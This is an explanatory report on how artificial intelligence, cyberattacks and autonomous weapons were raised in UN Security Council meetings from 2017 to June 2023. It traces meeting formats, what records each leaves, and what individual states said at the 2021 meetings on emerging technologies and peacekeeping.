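# Artificial intelligence in UN Security Council debates, 2017 to June 2023

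## How could AI come up in the Security Council before it had a meeting of its own?

The Security Council is the UN organ with primary responsibility for international peace and security. It has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten members elected for two-year terms. It held its first formal meeting devoted to artificial intelligence on 18 July 2023. Before then, AI had come up in meetings that members had called on terrorism, cyberattacks, the protection of civilians, peacekeeping and "emerging technologies". The Council has never defined that last term, which usually covers AI, biotechnology, drones and digital tools. How much of this earlier discussion can be traced depends on the type of meeting, because some types leave a full transcript and others leave almost no record.

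### Getting a subject onto the calendar

Earlier decisions determine much of the Council's monthly programme, since peacekeeping mandates need renewal before they expire and reports from UN officials fall due. The rest depends largely on the presidency, which passes to another member each month in English alphabetical order. According to *The UN Security Council Handbook*, published by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, the president usually adds events on subjects it considers particularly important, after consulting the other members. An elected member gets this chance once or twice in its two-year term. Other members can object, as in September 2018, when members could not agree on a monthly programme because the United States, then president, wanted a meeting on Nicaragua, though the meeting still took place.

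A formal meeting also needs an agenda item, and the Council has none for AI, cybersecurity or technology in general. Presidents instead use a broad item called "Maintenance of international peace and security". The cybersecurity debate of June 2021 and the AI meeting of July 2023 both took place under it, with the specific subject as a subtitle. The organiser normally explains that subject in a concept note, a short paper with background and questions for speakers.

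A delegation can mention AI in its statement at a meeting about something else without using any of these procedures. Before July 2023, every mention of AI in a formal meeting came about in roughly this way.

Who gets to speak depends on the format. The UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2024), the current guide to its working methods, distinguishes several kinds of public meeting. In a briefing, invited speakers present first, often UN officials and sometimes outside experts, and Council members may then respond. In a debate, other UN member states may ask to take part if they are directly concerned or have a special interest. In an open debate, any member state may ask. Open debates can therefore produce many more statements. For the one on cybersecurity in June 2021, 47 delegations from outside the Council submitted written statements, in addition to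 the fifteen members' speeches.

Arria-formula meetings are informal meetings that one or more Council members can call without the agreement of the rest, and attendance is optional. They are named after Diego Arria, the Venezuelan ambassador who presided over the Council in March 1992. When no existing format allowed a priest to give members an eyewitness account of the violence in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Arria invited them to hear him over coffee in the delegates' lounge. Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Working Methods* (2020) counted one Arria-formula meeting in 2011 and 22 in 2019, a record at the time. Members have used the format to rehearse a subject before a formal debate and to discuss subjects on which they could not agree to meet formally, such as climate change and security in 2013. New technology was well suited to both uses.

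### What each kind of meeting leaves behind

Every public formal meeting of the Security Council has a verbatim record with the symbol S/PV and a running number. The record of the July 2023 meeting on AI is S/PV.9381. The English version contains speeches given in English and translations of the others. When a delegate spoke in Russian or Chinese, a translator chose the exact English wording, which matters if an argument depends on a single word.

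The pandemic interrupted this system. On 24 March 2020 the Council began meeting by video, but its members could not agree that these were formal meetings. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2020) describes the rest of that month as extremely busy for members and invisible to everybody else, because members had not agreed to announce the sessions, webcast them or keep records. The Dominican Republic took over the presidency in April and negotiated a remedy, which its ambassador, Singer Weisinger (2020), set out in *Letter dated 2 April 2020 from the President of the Security Council*. In place of verbatim records, the president would circulate a compilation of statements from participants who asked to be included, within 48 hours of an open videoconference.

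These compilations have ordinary document numbers, so a search of S/PV records alone misses them. The statements from the June 2021 cybersecurity debate are in S/2021/621, the UN Security Council's 128-page *Letter dated 1 July 2021 from the President of the Security Council* (2021). Under the April 2020 terms, delegations supplied their own texts, so a compilation is good evidence of their prepared positions but weaker evidence of what they said on the day.

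Arria-formula meetings leave the fewest records. They have no official transcript and usually no outcome, and according to Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2019), the monthly programme on the UN website does not list them. Since August 2016 the UN has webcast many of them, including 17 of the 22 held in 2019. Closed meetings normally have no public recording. Other sources are whatever delegations published on their own websites and the occasional concept note or summary that an organiser asked the Council to circulate. The UN now also offers speech-recognition transcripts of some meetings, but these have no official standing.

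### The technology meetings, 2016 to 2023

*Science and Technology at the United Nations Security Council (Part 2)* (Umayam and Niederberger, 2024) lists the Council's main events on cybersecurity and emerging technologies, thirteen of which took place between November 2016 and May 2023. The last column below adds the official written record, where one exists.

| Date | Format | Organisers and co-sponsors | Subject | Official record |
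|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2016 | Arria-formula | Spain, Senegal | Cybersecurity | None |
| Mar 2017 | Arria-formula | Ukraine | Hybrid wars | None |
| Mar 2020 | "Any other business" in closed consultations | Estonia, UK, US | Cyber threats and hybrid warfare | None |
| May 2020 | Arria-formula | Estonia, with Belgium, Dominican Republic, Indonesia, Kenya | Cyber stability and conflict prevention | None |
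| Aug 2020 | Arria-formula | Indonesia, with Belgium, Estonia, Viet Nam and the International Committee of the Red Cross | Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | None |
| Oct 2020 | Arria-formula | Belgium, China, Dominican Republic, Estonia, France, Germany, Niger, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, South Africa | Education in conflict, including digital technology | None |
| May 2021 | Arria-formula | China, with Kenya, Mexico, Egypt, South Africa, United Arab Emirates | Emerging technologies | None |
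| Jun 2021 | Open debate, by video | Estonia | Cybersecurity | S/2021/621 |
| Aug 2021 | Open debate | India | Technology and peacekeeping | S/PV.8838 |
| Oct 2021 | Arria-formula, closed | Kenya | Hate speech and social media | None |
| Dec 2021 | Arria-formula, closed | Estonia, UK | Effects of cyberattacks on civilians | None |
| May 2022 | Briefing | US | Digital technologies | S/PV.9039 |
| May 2023 | Arria-formula | Albania, US, with Ecuador, Estonia | Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | None |

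Nine of the thirteen were Arria-formula meetings, and only two of the thirteen, those of August 2021 and May 2022, have an S/PV transcript. So the meetings where AI was most likely to come up are mostly the least documented. Cybersecurity was the most common subject. AI was a named topic at only one, China's meeting of May 2021, alongside digital technology, biotechnology and new materials.

Umayam and Niederberger observe that permanent members initiated or co-sponsored fewer than half of the events. This is narrowly true up to May 2023 (six of thirteen), but their full table runs to April 2024, and over that longer period the share is exactly half (eight of sixteen). Estonia is listed for seven of the thirteen events up to May 2023. It had made cybersecurity one of the main themes of its campaign for a 2020–2021 seat (Security Council Report, *June 2021 Monthly Forecast*, 2021), and it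 continued to co-sponsor meetings after its term ended. Russia organised none. The pattern fits how the presidency and the Arria formula work, since both let a small state with a strong interest put its subject before the other fourteen members.

Umayam and Niederberger's list includes only meetings with technology as an explicit topic or subtopic. It leaves out, for example, a debate on the Middle East that Poland initiated in August 2019, in which speakers mentioned cybersecurity although it was not formally part of the subject. It would also leave out a remark about AI in a debate on terrorism or on civilians in war.

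### Which meeting was the first?

Accounts of this period describe several meetings as firsts, but by different criteria. The meeting that China organised on 17 May 2021 was the first Arria-formula meeting on emerging technologies as such. The Council then held a debate on cybersecurity on 29 June. The UN press account *‘Explosive’ Growth of Digital Technologies Creating New Potential for Conflict* called it the Council's "first-ever open debate" on peace and security in cyberspace, and Umayam and Niederberger call it the first formal meeting on cybersecurity.

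The word "formal" is a little awkward there, because the debate took place by video and members had never agreed that their videoconferences counted as formal meetings. That is why this one has a letter and no S/PV number. The description is fair in substance, since the meeting was public, Estonia convened it as president, and ministers or heads of government spoke for most of the members. Umayam and Niederberger also write in their summary that the first formal meeting dedicated to technology was in 2016. This looks like a slip, because their table lists the 2016 event as an Arria-formula meeting.

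Security Council Report's *July 2023 Monthly Forecast* (2023) described the coming British event as the first formal Council meeting "focused exclusively on AI", but said that AI-related issues had already come up in some earlier formal and Arria-formula meetings. A second formal meeting devoted to AI followed in December 2024, under the American presidency.

### Where states were already discussing it

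The Security Council took up information technology and security later than the General Assembly, in which every UN member has a seat. The Assembly had been passing resolutions on the subject since the late 1990s. From 2004 it set up six successive Groups of Governmental Experts, small panels asked to recommend how states should behave in cyberspace. The effort split in 2018, when the United States sponsored the resolution that created the sixth group and Russia sponsored another that created an Open-Ended Working Group on the same subject. Both bodies finished shortly before Estonia's debate of June 2021, and both reaffirmed that international law, including the UN Charter, applies to what states do with digital technology.

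States discussed autonomous weapons separately, in Geneva. In 2016, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, set up a Group of Governmental Experts there on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. According to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025), UN discussion of AI in connection with peace and security has taken place mainly in specialised forums like this one.

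Members reluctant to discuss these subjects in the Council could point to the other UN forums that already handled them. At the June 2021 debate the Russian representative said that the General Assembly remained the main platform for cybersecurity, and opposed any attempt to use the Council to revise what Assembly bodies had agreed. Russia has since raised a similar concern about AI, that the Council might pre-empt the results of the Geneva talks. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a preview of the December 2024 meeting, Security Council Report expected other members to reply that the Council has to keep up with technology to anticipate threats. The disagreement is partly about duplication and partly about power, since all member states take part in the Assembly but five can veto Council decisions.

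### Could anyone count the references?

In *The UN Security Council debates 1995-2017*, Schoenfeld, Eckhard and colleagues (2019) built a dataset from the S/PV transcripts. They converted the transcripts to plain text, split them into speeches using the standard form of address that opens each one ("Mr.", "The President" and so on), and labelled each speech with its speaker and country. That version has 65,393 speeches from 4,460 meetings. A later version covers 1992 to 2023 and has 106,302 speeches from 6,233 public meetings. It also marks speeches given by videoconference, which should help with the gap in 2020 and 2021.

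A still longer dataset, *The Security Council in Its Entirety* (2025), contains every available public transcript from 1946 to 2024, more than 87 million words. The *Corpus of Resolutions* (2025) provides resolutions, drafts and meeting records in machine-readable form.

Nobody appears to have published a count of references to AI from any of these for 2017 to June 2023. The closest is a set of word frequencies in Digital Watch's *Just-in-time reporting from the UN Security Council*, which covers 583 speeches at ten meetings between January 2023 and October 2024. Ten meetings, some of them held after June 2023, are too few to show a trend across the whole period.

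Any count of AI mentions would have to allow for the growing number of Council speeches. Schoenfeld and colleagues found about 3,000 speeches a year from 2008 and 5,400 in 2017, largely because open debates with long lists of outside speakers had become more common. More mentions of AI might therefore reflect only more speeches, so a rate per thousand speeches would be safer than a raw total. Choosing search terms is harder. "Artificial intelligence" is easy to find, but a delegate who warned about "autonomous weapons" or "new technologies" may or may not have had AI in mind, and somebody has to read the speech to decide.

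## Where did AI appear in debates on terrorism, cyberattacks and the protection of civilians?

AI was a marginal subject in the Council's debates on terrorism, cyberattacks and the protection of civilians. Much of what was said about AI on these topics came from UN officials and outside experts, in written reports or in speeches outside the chamber. Only a few states raised autonomous weapons in the annual debates on protecting civilians. In December 2024, Security Council Report listed seven recent Council meetings on AI and related technology, none of which was a debate on terrorism, cyberattacks or civilians.

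### A debate on new threats, December 2017

On 20 December 2017 Japan, then president, held an open debate on "complex contemporary challenges" to peace and security. The subject was broad and about sixty states took part, but AI seems not to have come up. The United Nations press summary, *Prevention, Development Must Be at Centre of All Efforts*, covers the speeches one by one and contains no reference to AI, robots or autonomous weapons. It records more than twenty speakers mentioning climate change and five mentioning cyber threats: Secretary-General António Guterres and the delegates of Uruguay, Colombia, Germany and Lithuania, the last also speaking for Latvia and Estonia.

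In the official transcript, UN Security Council's *Addressing complex contemporary challenges to international peace and security* (2017), the Japanese ambassador, Koro Bessho, spoke of new frontiers "in cyberspace and outer space". The summary mentions only outer space. It could have left out a later speaker's aside about AI in the same way, so it is good evidence that nobody made AI a main point but weaker evidence that nobody mentioned it. Guterres, whose speech opens the transcript, did not mention AI. His concern about technology was that it had made it easier for extremists to communicate, recruit followers and "broadcast distorted narratives of grievance".

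Russia also used the debate to make an early version of its later argument about cybersecurity and AI. Bessho said that a broader view of security did not mean encroaching on other UN bodies, "as some may fear". According to the United Nations summary, the Russian delegate, Petr Iliichev, did not object to the General Assembly and other organs considering how security was linked to social, economic and environmental questions, but said that the Council had no capacity in those areas and should keep to its basic responsibilities. Egypt, Ethiopia and China also told the UN's organs to stay within their mandates, though the discussion was mainly about development and climate change.

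### Terrorism

The Council hears regular briefings on the Islamic State group, which UN documents call ISIL or Da'esh. On 11 February 2019, Vladimir Voronkov, head of the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism, and the head of the Counter-Terrorism Committee's expert staff described a covert network that still had access to hundreds of millions of dollars and knew how to exploit new technologies. *ISIL/Da'esh Continues Evolution into Covert Global Network*, the UN press account of the briefing, mentions mobile payments and blockchain, the shared digital ledger behind cryptocurrencies, in its headlines. On 28 March, the Council debated terrorist financing and adopted resolution 2462, which asks states to assess the risks of virtual assets and crowdfunding.

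Five days after that debate, Voronkov devoted a whole speech to AI at an event outside the Council. Georgia, the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates had organised it with Interpol and UNICRI, the UN's institute for research on crime and justice. In *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, Voronkov (2019) said terrorists were "likely to try to weaponize" new technologies, and gave drones, AI and synthetic biology as examples. His warning about AI was a forecast, and the only evidence he offered concerned drones. Islamic State had reportedly used commercial ones for surveillance in Syria and had armed them with grenades during the battle for Mosul in 2017.

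Most of what he said about AI was favourable. He thought robotic patrols could help police in remote border areas and that AI, combined with large amounts of data, could help detect or even predict terrorist crimes. Machine learning was already finding terrorist material on social media, and he expected it to get faster at removing videos such as the footage of the attack in Christchurch, New Zealand, the previous month. He wanted all these tools to feed into a single command centre.

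The UN's most senior counter-terrorism official attached some conditions. He said states in the global south suffered most from terrorism and often could not afford the technology, so richer states and companies should share it. He called some of the tools "highly intrusive" and said governments had to respect human rights when they used them. He also asked, without answering, "Should a robot be enabled to kill a human being based on code?", a question that belonged more to the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons than to counter-terrorism.

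Voronkov gave this speech outside the Council, though he briefed the Council often and the UN publishes both kinds of speech on its website in much the same form. The speech shows that his office was thinking about AI by the spring of 2019 and that three governments were interested enough to help organise the event, but it is not evidence of Council members' views.

The Counter-Terrorism Committee, a subsidiary body of the Council with the same fifteen members, held a special meeting on new technology in Mumbai and New Delhi on 28 and 29 October 2022. India, which chaired the Committee that year, hosted the meeting, and the Committee adopted the Delhi Declaration on countering the use of new and emerging technologies for terrorist purposes. The meeting's three themes were the internet and social media, new methods of payment and fundraising, and drones. AI was not a separate theme, although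 India and the United Arab Emirates had both raised terrorist use of it in the Council that May. The members agreed to work towards non-binding guiding principles on the same three themes.

Terrorist groups were already using social media, online fundraising and drones, so governments had cases to discuss, while in 2019 and 2022 AI was still something that such groups might use. After the Council's August 2026 briefing on Islamic State, UN News' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reported that the group, Al-Qaida and their affiliates "are using artificial intelligence" and other emerging technologies.

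### Cyberattacks

Before 2016 the Council discussed digital technology mostly as something terrorists could exploit, a risk it formally recognised in resolution 2129 of 2013. Its later meetings on cyberattacks were about what states did to each other, which made them much more hostile. Umayam and Niederberger found that digital subjects led to direct confrontation between members far more often than climate change or women's role in peace and security did.

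In March 2017, Ukraine held an Arria-formula meeting on hybrid wars and how new technology, including cyberattacks and propaganda, had changed warfare. In his opening remarks, the Ukrainian ambassador, Volodymyr Yelchenko, said Russia's aggression against Ukraine was the most cited example of hybrid war. In early 2020 Georgia, which was not a Council member, wrote to the Council alleging a coordinated cyberattack on its government and media websites. Estonia, the United Kingdom and the United States raised the letter in closed consultations on 5 March, then told the press that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, had carried out the attack "in an attempt to sow discord". According to Estonia's UN mission, the Council had never before discussed a specific cyberattack.

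AI was not a listed topic at any of these meetings. Umayam and Niederberger's table gives the subtopics of each event, mostly taken from the organisers' concept notes. The entries for cybersecurity are listed below.

| Meeting | What the organisers asked members to discuss |
|---|---|
| Hybrid wars, March 2017 | New technologies and strategies in warfare, including cyber tools and propaganda |
| Cyber threats, March 2020 | Malicious use of cyber tools |
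| Cyber stability, May 2020 | Existing norms, cooperation and help for states with weaker defences |
| Critical infrastructure, August 2020 | Cyberattacks on infrastructure |
| Open debate, June 2021 | Peace and security in cyberspace |
| Effects on civilians, December 2021 | Attacks on critical civilian infrastructure |
| Critical infrastructure, May 2023 | States' duty to act against threats from their own territory, and partnerships with companies |

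The last row is the most surprising. Albania and the United States called that meeting less than two months before the Council's first meeting on AI, when ChatGPT had been public for half a year, yet AI was not on the list. In December 2023, Albania and the United Arab Emirates included AI's use in cyberattacks in an Arria-formula meeting on AI and disinformation.

A list of topics cannot rule out that someone mentioned AI in a speech, but the choice of invited speakers suggests that the organisers had in mind rules for states and the protection of hospitals and power grids. In May 2020 Estonia invited the UN's disarmament chief, a technology policy expert from an American think tank and an official from Singapore's cybersecurity agency. That August Indonesia invited speakers from the UN's humanitarian office, its disarmament research institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross.

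Members had also still not agreed on when a cyberattack became a matter for the Council or how to define cyberterrorism. Proving who was behind an attack required information that intelligence services and a few companies had but most Council members lacked. These problems existed whether or not the attacker had used AI, so bringing AI into the discussion would have complicated it without helping either side.

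Russia objected to the Council's involvement, and not only in the June 2021 debate. Umayam and Niederberger describe it as openly contesting the Council's responsibility for digital subjects in general. They also report that some states accepted that humanitarian law applied in cyberspace but preferred to discuss it in the Assembly's Open-Ended Working Group, and that some might prefer another venue for the effects of emerging technologies on terrorist recruitment and funding. Russia's interest was not only procedural, since it was the state that others accused at these meetings. But the Assembly had worked on the subject for longer, and an elected member with no complaint against anyone could reasonably have agreed with Russia about where it belonged.

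### Autonomous weapons and the protection of civilians

The Council has debated the protection of civilians in armed conflict since 1999, and the Secretary-General now reports to it on the subject every year. AI came up in these debates mainly in connection with lethal autonomous weapons. States discuss the two together because software that recognises targets would let a weapon choose them, although not every such weapon needs AI in the modern sense.

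Minor (2020), in *Protecting Civilians as an International Policy Agenda*, used the official record of the open debate of 23 May 2019 to sort the subjects raised in 82 statements by states and groups of states. The study was done for Article 36, a British organisation that works to reduce harm from weapons. Of the 82 statements, 42 mentioned weapons or disarmament in some way. Twenty raised the use of explosive weapons in towns and cities, and about ten raised landmines and other explosives left behind by war. Only a "few" raised armed drones or autonomous weapons. Minor groups these two together and does not name the states, so the number that spoke specifically about autonomous weapons may be very small.

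Some delegations that might have been expected to raise autonomous weapons did not. The Holy See had called for a ban on these weapons in the Geneva talks years before, but did not mention them in this debate. *Statement by H.E. Archbishop Bernardito Auza* (Auza, 2019) covers attacks on schools and hospitals, the obstruction of aid and the illegal trade in small arms.

Minor gives some reasons why weapons other than explosive ones got little attention, and these reasons apply well to autonomous weapons. Governments tend to send disarmament specialists to Geneva but cover the protection of civilians from New York, and the two groups of diplomats do not necessarily share what they know. Speaking time is short, and many delegations feel obliged to address the themes in the president's concept note, which in 2019 included peacekeeping mandates and communities' role in their own protection. Another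 104 countries appeared only through group statements, which can reduce a position to what the whole group accepts. A state's silence in the debate is therefore weak evidence of its policy.

Minor's other explanation concerns how states think of weapons. Seventy of the 82 statements mentioned international humanitarian law, the rules on how parties may fight. When discussing it, states often treated a weapon as a neutral tool that carries out its user's intention, and blamed harm to civilians on users who break the law. Autonomous weapons don't fit this view well, because the usual worry is that they could attack something their users never intended. A state that wanted to keep the discussion on compliance with existing law therefore had a reason to leave them out.

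A year later Guterres raised the subject himself. In his report for the debate of 27 May 2020, he urged states to agree quickly on the "limitations and obligations that should be applied to autonomy in weapons". He believed that all sides accepted the need for some human control or judgement over the use of force, and noted that a growing number of states wanted a prohibition. Acheson (2020) quotes these passages in *UN Security Council discusses but fails to enact real protection of civilians*, a critical account of the debate for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom.

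Acheson found that France was the only Council member to take up the point. France said that lethal weapons with autonomous features raised concerns for the protection of civilians, and welcomed the "substantial progress" that states had made in Geneva towards guiding principles. This is one of the clearest references by a Council member in any of these debates, but it was cautious, because France was supporting a process that had produced non-binding principles when others wanted a treaty. It was similarly cautious on explosive weapons, where it backed a political declaration but did not want to "stigmatize" the weapons themselves.

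The League belongs to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons, and Acheson argues that guiding principles are not enough to protect anyone. The finding about France is probably more reliable for this reason, since a campaigner would have good reason to notice and publicise a second or third reference. The finding covers only Council members, so it does not show what other states may have put in writing.

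Guterres continued to call for a treaty in these reports, including the one he was due to present to the Council in May 2025. By then, more than 120 countries supported negotiating a treaty (Human Rights Watch, 2025).

### The drone in Libya

The most widely quoted passage about autonomous weapons in any Council document of this period came from the Panel of Experts on Libya, a small group of independent investigators who monitor the arms embargo and other sanctions for the Council. Their report of March 2021, S/2021/229, describes fighting a year earlier, when forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar were retreating from the area around Tripoli. The experts wrote that combat drones, or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", had "hunted down and remotely engaged" the retreating troops and their supply convoys.

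The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge and destroys itself when it attacks. According to the experts, these systems could attack without a data link to an operator. They called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability, meaning that a soldier could launch the weapon and leave it to find a target.

In May 2021 news outlets picked up the passage and reported that a drone might have attacked people without human instruction for the first time. The passage describes what the weapons could do, but does not state whether any Kargu-2 was operating autonomously when it attacked or whether it killed anybody. The word "remotely" suggests that there was an operator. Zachary Kallenborn, an American researcher on drones, wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that if an autonomous attack had killed someone, it would probably be the first known case. The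 manufacturer's chief executive denied that the Kargu could select and attack a target without an operator pressing a button, but the company had advertised machine learning and autonomous operation.

Both sides had reasons to describe the drone as they did. A manufacturer benefits from making its product sound advanced, but not if someone then suggests that the product has killed people without human supervision. The experts were investigating breaches of an arms embargo, so the Kargu-2's presence in Libya mattered much more to them than how it had chosen its targets. Wreckage can show that the drone was there, but to determine how it chose its targets, investigators would have needed its flight data or testimony from whoever launched it, and the report contains neither.

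## What did states say about AI at the 2021 meetings on emerging technologies and peacekeeping?

Only a few states mentioned AI by name at these meetings, and they raised different points. At the Arria-formula meeting that China organised on 17 May 2021, the United Arab Emirates promoted its national AI strategy, India warned about governments using AI to violate human rights, and Ireland raised the problem of biased data. At India's open debate on peacekeeping on 18 August, Secretary-General António Guterres and three of the fifteen Council members named AI, mostly as a useful tool. The Council's presidential statement for that debate referred to technology but did not name AI.

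### China's choice of subject

China held the Council presidency in May 2021 and organised the meeting with two other Council members, Kenya and Mexico, and with Egypt, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The subject surprised some diplomats, because China usually prefers a narrow agenda and had repeatedly opposed discussing climate change in the Council. *China's Agenda for May* (2021), published by the news site PassBlue, quotes a Council diplomat as saying that colleagues were "just trying to work out what China is seeking". The diplomat suggested that China wanted governments alone to decide how the world uses technologies such as facial recognition, and that the Council suited this aim because it is a body of governments.

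That reason was an anonymous diplomat's guess. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, gave other reasons at a press briefing on 3 May. He said he wanted to equip the UN with new technology, help states cooperate on it and stop terrorists from misusing it.

Security Council Report's *Arria-formula Meeting on the Impact of Emerging Technologies* (2021) summarises the concept note, in which the organisers defined emerging technologies as those "whose development and application are still largely unrealized" and listed AI first among four categories. The definition was odd because their own examples included drones that peacekeepers were already using. The organisers asked members how the Council could use such technologies in peacekeeping, counter-terrorism and non-proliferation, how to stop armed groups from abusing them, and how to narrow the technology gap between countries.

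In an earlier draft that PassBlue obtained, China expressed more concern about states, warning that the militarisation of these technologies could "lower the threshold of warfare, trigger arms races" and worsen regional tensions. Security Council Report's summary of the final note mentions militarisation mainly in connection with terrorism. China may have softened the passage to attract co-sponsors, which it was still seeking in early May, or the summary may have left out the warning.

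Three people briefed the meeting: Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief; Maria-Francesca Spatolisano, who was running the office of the UN's technology envoy; and Vincent Boulanin, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). SIPRI reported that Boulanin covered trends in emerging technologies, their opportunities and risks, and how to govern them, but its account has nothing specific on AI. The UN disarmament office's notice, *High Representative addresses UN Security Council on the impact of emerging technologies* (UNODA, 2021), confirms that Nakamitsu gave a briefing but doesn't describe it. *China Daily* reported only that the two UN officials discussed the subject in light of their own work. There is no transcript, so the UN's video is the only full record of what the three said about AI.

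### Who named AI in May

The table covers nine of the more than forty states that attended. It draws on full statements for the United Arab Emirates, India, Ireland and Japan, and on press reports or transcribed extracts for the others, so only Japan's "no" is firm.

| State | Named AI? | Point closest to AI |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Yes | National AI strategy, AI tools in peace talks |
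| India | Yes | AI used by states to violate human rights |
| Ireland | Yes | Biased datasets, AI in war crimes investigations |
| Japan | No | Autonomous weapons, surveillance |
| China | Not in its five proposals | New technologies in armed conflict |
| United States | Not in the extracts | Facial recognition |
| United Kingdom | Not in the extracts | Surveillance by authoritarian states |
| Kenya | Not in the extracts | Rivalry between great powers over the internet |
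| Viet Nam | Not in the press summary | Drones in peacekeeping |

The Emirates were the most enthusiastic about AI. Their representative said they had appointed a minister of state for AI in 2017 and had a national AI strategy running to 2031. According to the text published by the UAE Mission to the UN, the UN had recently used "AI-powered tools to support peace negotiations in war-torn countries", and the Emirates were co-hosting a panel on AI and peacemaking later that day. Their worries were about extremists on social media and had little to do with AI. The Emirates expected to join the Council in 2022 and promised to make technology a priority there.

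India's statement had the most to do with war. Naidu (2021), India's deputy ambassador, argued in *The impact of Emerging Technologies on International Peace and Security* that giving more decisions to machines, shortening response times and lowering the threshold for using force could lead to miscalculation and accidental escalation. If machines detect a threat and respond quickly, officials have less time to notice that the threat was not real. Naidu also said that machine learning and large datasets could make terrorist attacks deadlier, including cross-border attacks supported by states, an accusation India often makes against Pakistan. He referred to AI by name when he called for attention to states' use of it "for violation of human rights and enforcement of draconian laws", but did not say which states.

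Ireland was more concerned with how AI systems work. In *Statement by Ambassador Kelly at Arria Meeting on Emerging Technologies*, the Irish ambassador warned that datasets "can replicate and amplify social biases with unacceptable consequences", and said Ireland's forthcoming AI strategy would address discriminatory effects. Kelly treated lethal autonomous weapons as a separate subject and repeated Ireland's view that humans must keep control over decisions to use force.

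Ishikane's statement for Japan (2021) also raised autonomous weapons, but only to support the talks already under way elsewhere, and dealt more with surveillance and the theft of technology. Bangladesh's ambassador began with the "fourth industrial revolution", a phrase that usually covers AI and much else (Fatima, 2021, *Statement by H.E. Ms. Rabab Fatima*). Viet Nam's delegate praised the use of drones to protect civilians in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the Central African Republic and Mali, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam calls for use of emerging technologies for right purposes*.

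China's own contribution was a list of five proposals, which CGTN's *China proposes solutions to develop and govern emerging technologies* set out in full:

1. Help all countries, especially developing ones, to share in new technology.
2. Encourage competition and oppose monopolies, "technological hegemony" and barriers to trade in technology.
3. Write international rules, with governments consulting each other and other groups taking part.
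4. Pay special attention to new technologies in armed conflict, keep them from terrorists and use them more in peacekeeping.
5. Give the UN the central role.

The second was probably a complaint about American restrictions on Chinese technology companies. The third went a little further towards including companies and civil society than PassBlue's diplomat had expected, but it still left the decisions to governments. The fourth came closest to military AI, and China published a separate paper on that subject later that year.

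The American representative was much more pointed, saying that some governments were using facial recognition and genetic sequencing "to assert political and social control" and to target journalists and human rights defenders. Facial recognition is a form of AI, so this was a criticism of how states used AI, even if the speaker did not call it that. The British representative criticised authoritarian states that used surveillance technology to persecute citizens, and gave Myanmar's military government, which had shut down the internet, as an example of censorship. Umayam and Niederberger considered China "unambiguously" a target, though neither representative accused it by name in the passages they transcribed from the video.

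Kenya was a co-organiser but did not follow China's line. Its representative warned about great powers competing over the future of the internet and wanted the UN to protect "a broad middle ground" for countries like Kenya. This criticism could apply equally to the United States and China.

### Did the meeting agree on anything?

CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, reported that the participants had "agreed to share benefits of the emerging technologies", prevent a digital gap and control risks through cooperation. An Arria-formula meeting adopts nothing, so "agreed" can only mean that the speakers expressed similar views. They probably did, since no state is likely to speak against such general aims.

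A week later, Megan Roberts, then director of policy planning at the United Nations Foundation, wrote in *The UN Security Council Tackles Emerging Technologies* that the main disagreement was over who should make the rules. Many states and the UN itself wanted companies, researchers and civil society involved, while other states saw technology policy as a matter for governments. Belarus went furthest, arguing that each state had an exclusive right to set digital policy on its own territory. Russia had made similar arguments before but did not take part in the meeting.

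Roberts also found a divide between countries that had advanced technology and those that did not. Some states feared an arms race in AI and other fields, in which armies might deploy weapons before anyone understood how they could fail. Others were uneasy that the few countries with such weapons would in practice set the rules for using them. The third divide was over what counted as a security threat. Some states counted only weapons and extremist groups, while many included surveillance, biased algorithms and disinformation. Roberts found that states agreed on two points. They thought that new technology, particularly AI and drones, could help peacekeepers, and they expected the Council to return to the subject.

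Umayam and Niederberger judged the meeting more harshly. They found that it touched on many issues "without leading to concrete results", had no shared definition of its subject and involved several confrontations. They quote the British representative, who also pointed out the lack of a shared definition during the meeting. They report that interviewees approved of how China had set the meeting up, because its concept note and opening remarks stressed benefits and invited cooperation, but their footnote for this cites only one interview. They also interviewed Roberts for their study, so the two accounts are not entirely independent.

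The lack of concrete results is a weak criticism, because a meeting in this format cannot produce any. Their finding about confrontation is better supported, because they quote the speeches, and it is compatible with Roberts's account. Garcia (2021), in *UN Role in Restraining the Dark Side of Emerging Technology*, was more generous, writing that this meeting and the June debate on cybersecurity had taken the subject to the highest level of UN diplomacy. This seems to overstate the importance of an informal video meeting.

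### India's debate on peacekeeping

In his May speech, Naidu also told members that India was helping the UN develop Unite Aware, software that gives a peacekeeping mission a shared, up-to-date picture of events around it. He hoped to launch it during India's presidency in August and asked the Council for support. India then made a debate on technology and peacekeeping one of the month's main events. Its foreign minister, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, chaired it on 18 August.

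The official transcript, UN Security Council's *8838th meeting* (2021), contains the term "artificial intelligence" four times, once each in the speeches of Guterres, Tunisia, Kenya and Ireland. None of the five permanent members used it, nor did India, which had raised AI in May. The count covers only speeches in the chamber. The UN published written statements from states outside the Council separately, in UN Security Council's *Letter dated 20 August 2021 from the President of the Security Council* (2021).

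Guterres gave the most concrete examples. The UN mission in Mali was using machine learning to analyse radio data for hate speech, as an automated warning of unrest. The mission in the Democratic Republic of the Congo was using an AI tool to monitor social media for what people thought of the mission. Because the Council's own missions were using these systems, AI was a more practical matter than it had been in May. Guterres did not say how accurate either system was or whether a warning had ever led peacekeepers to act.

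Tunisia wanted missions to use AI to analyse information about conflicts, and to use satellite maps and location data to find displaced people. Ireland saw AI as a way to improve early warning. Of the three, only Kenya presented AI as a threat. Its ambassador said that terrorists and insurgents were using "even elementary artificial intelligence" to plan and carry out attacks, but gave no example. This was a stronger claim than the UN's counter-terrorism chief had made in 2019, when he only predicted that terrorists would try to use AI.

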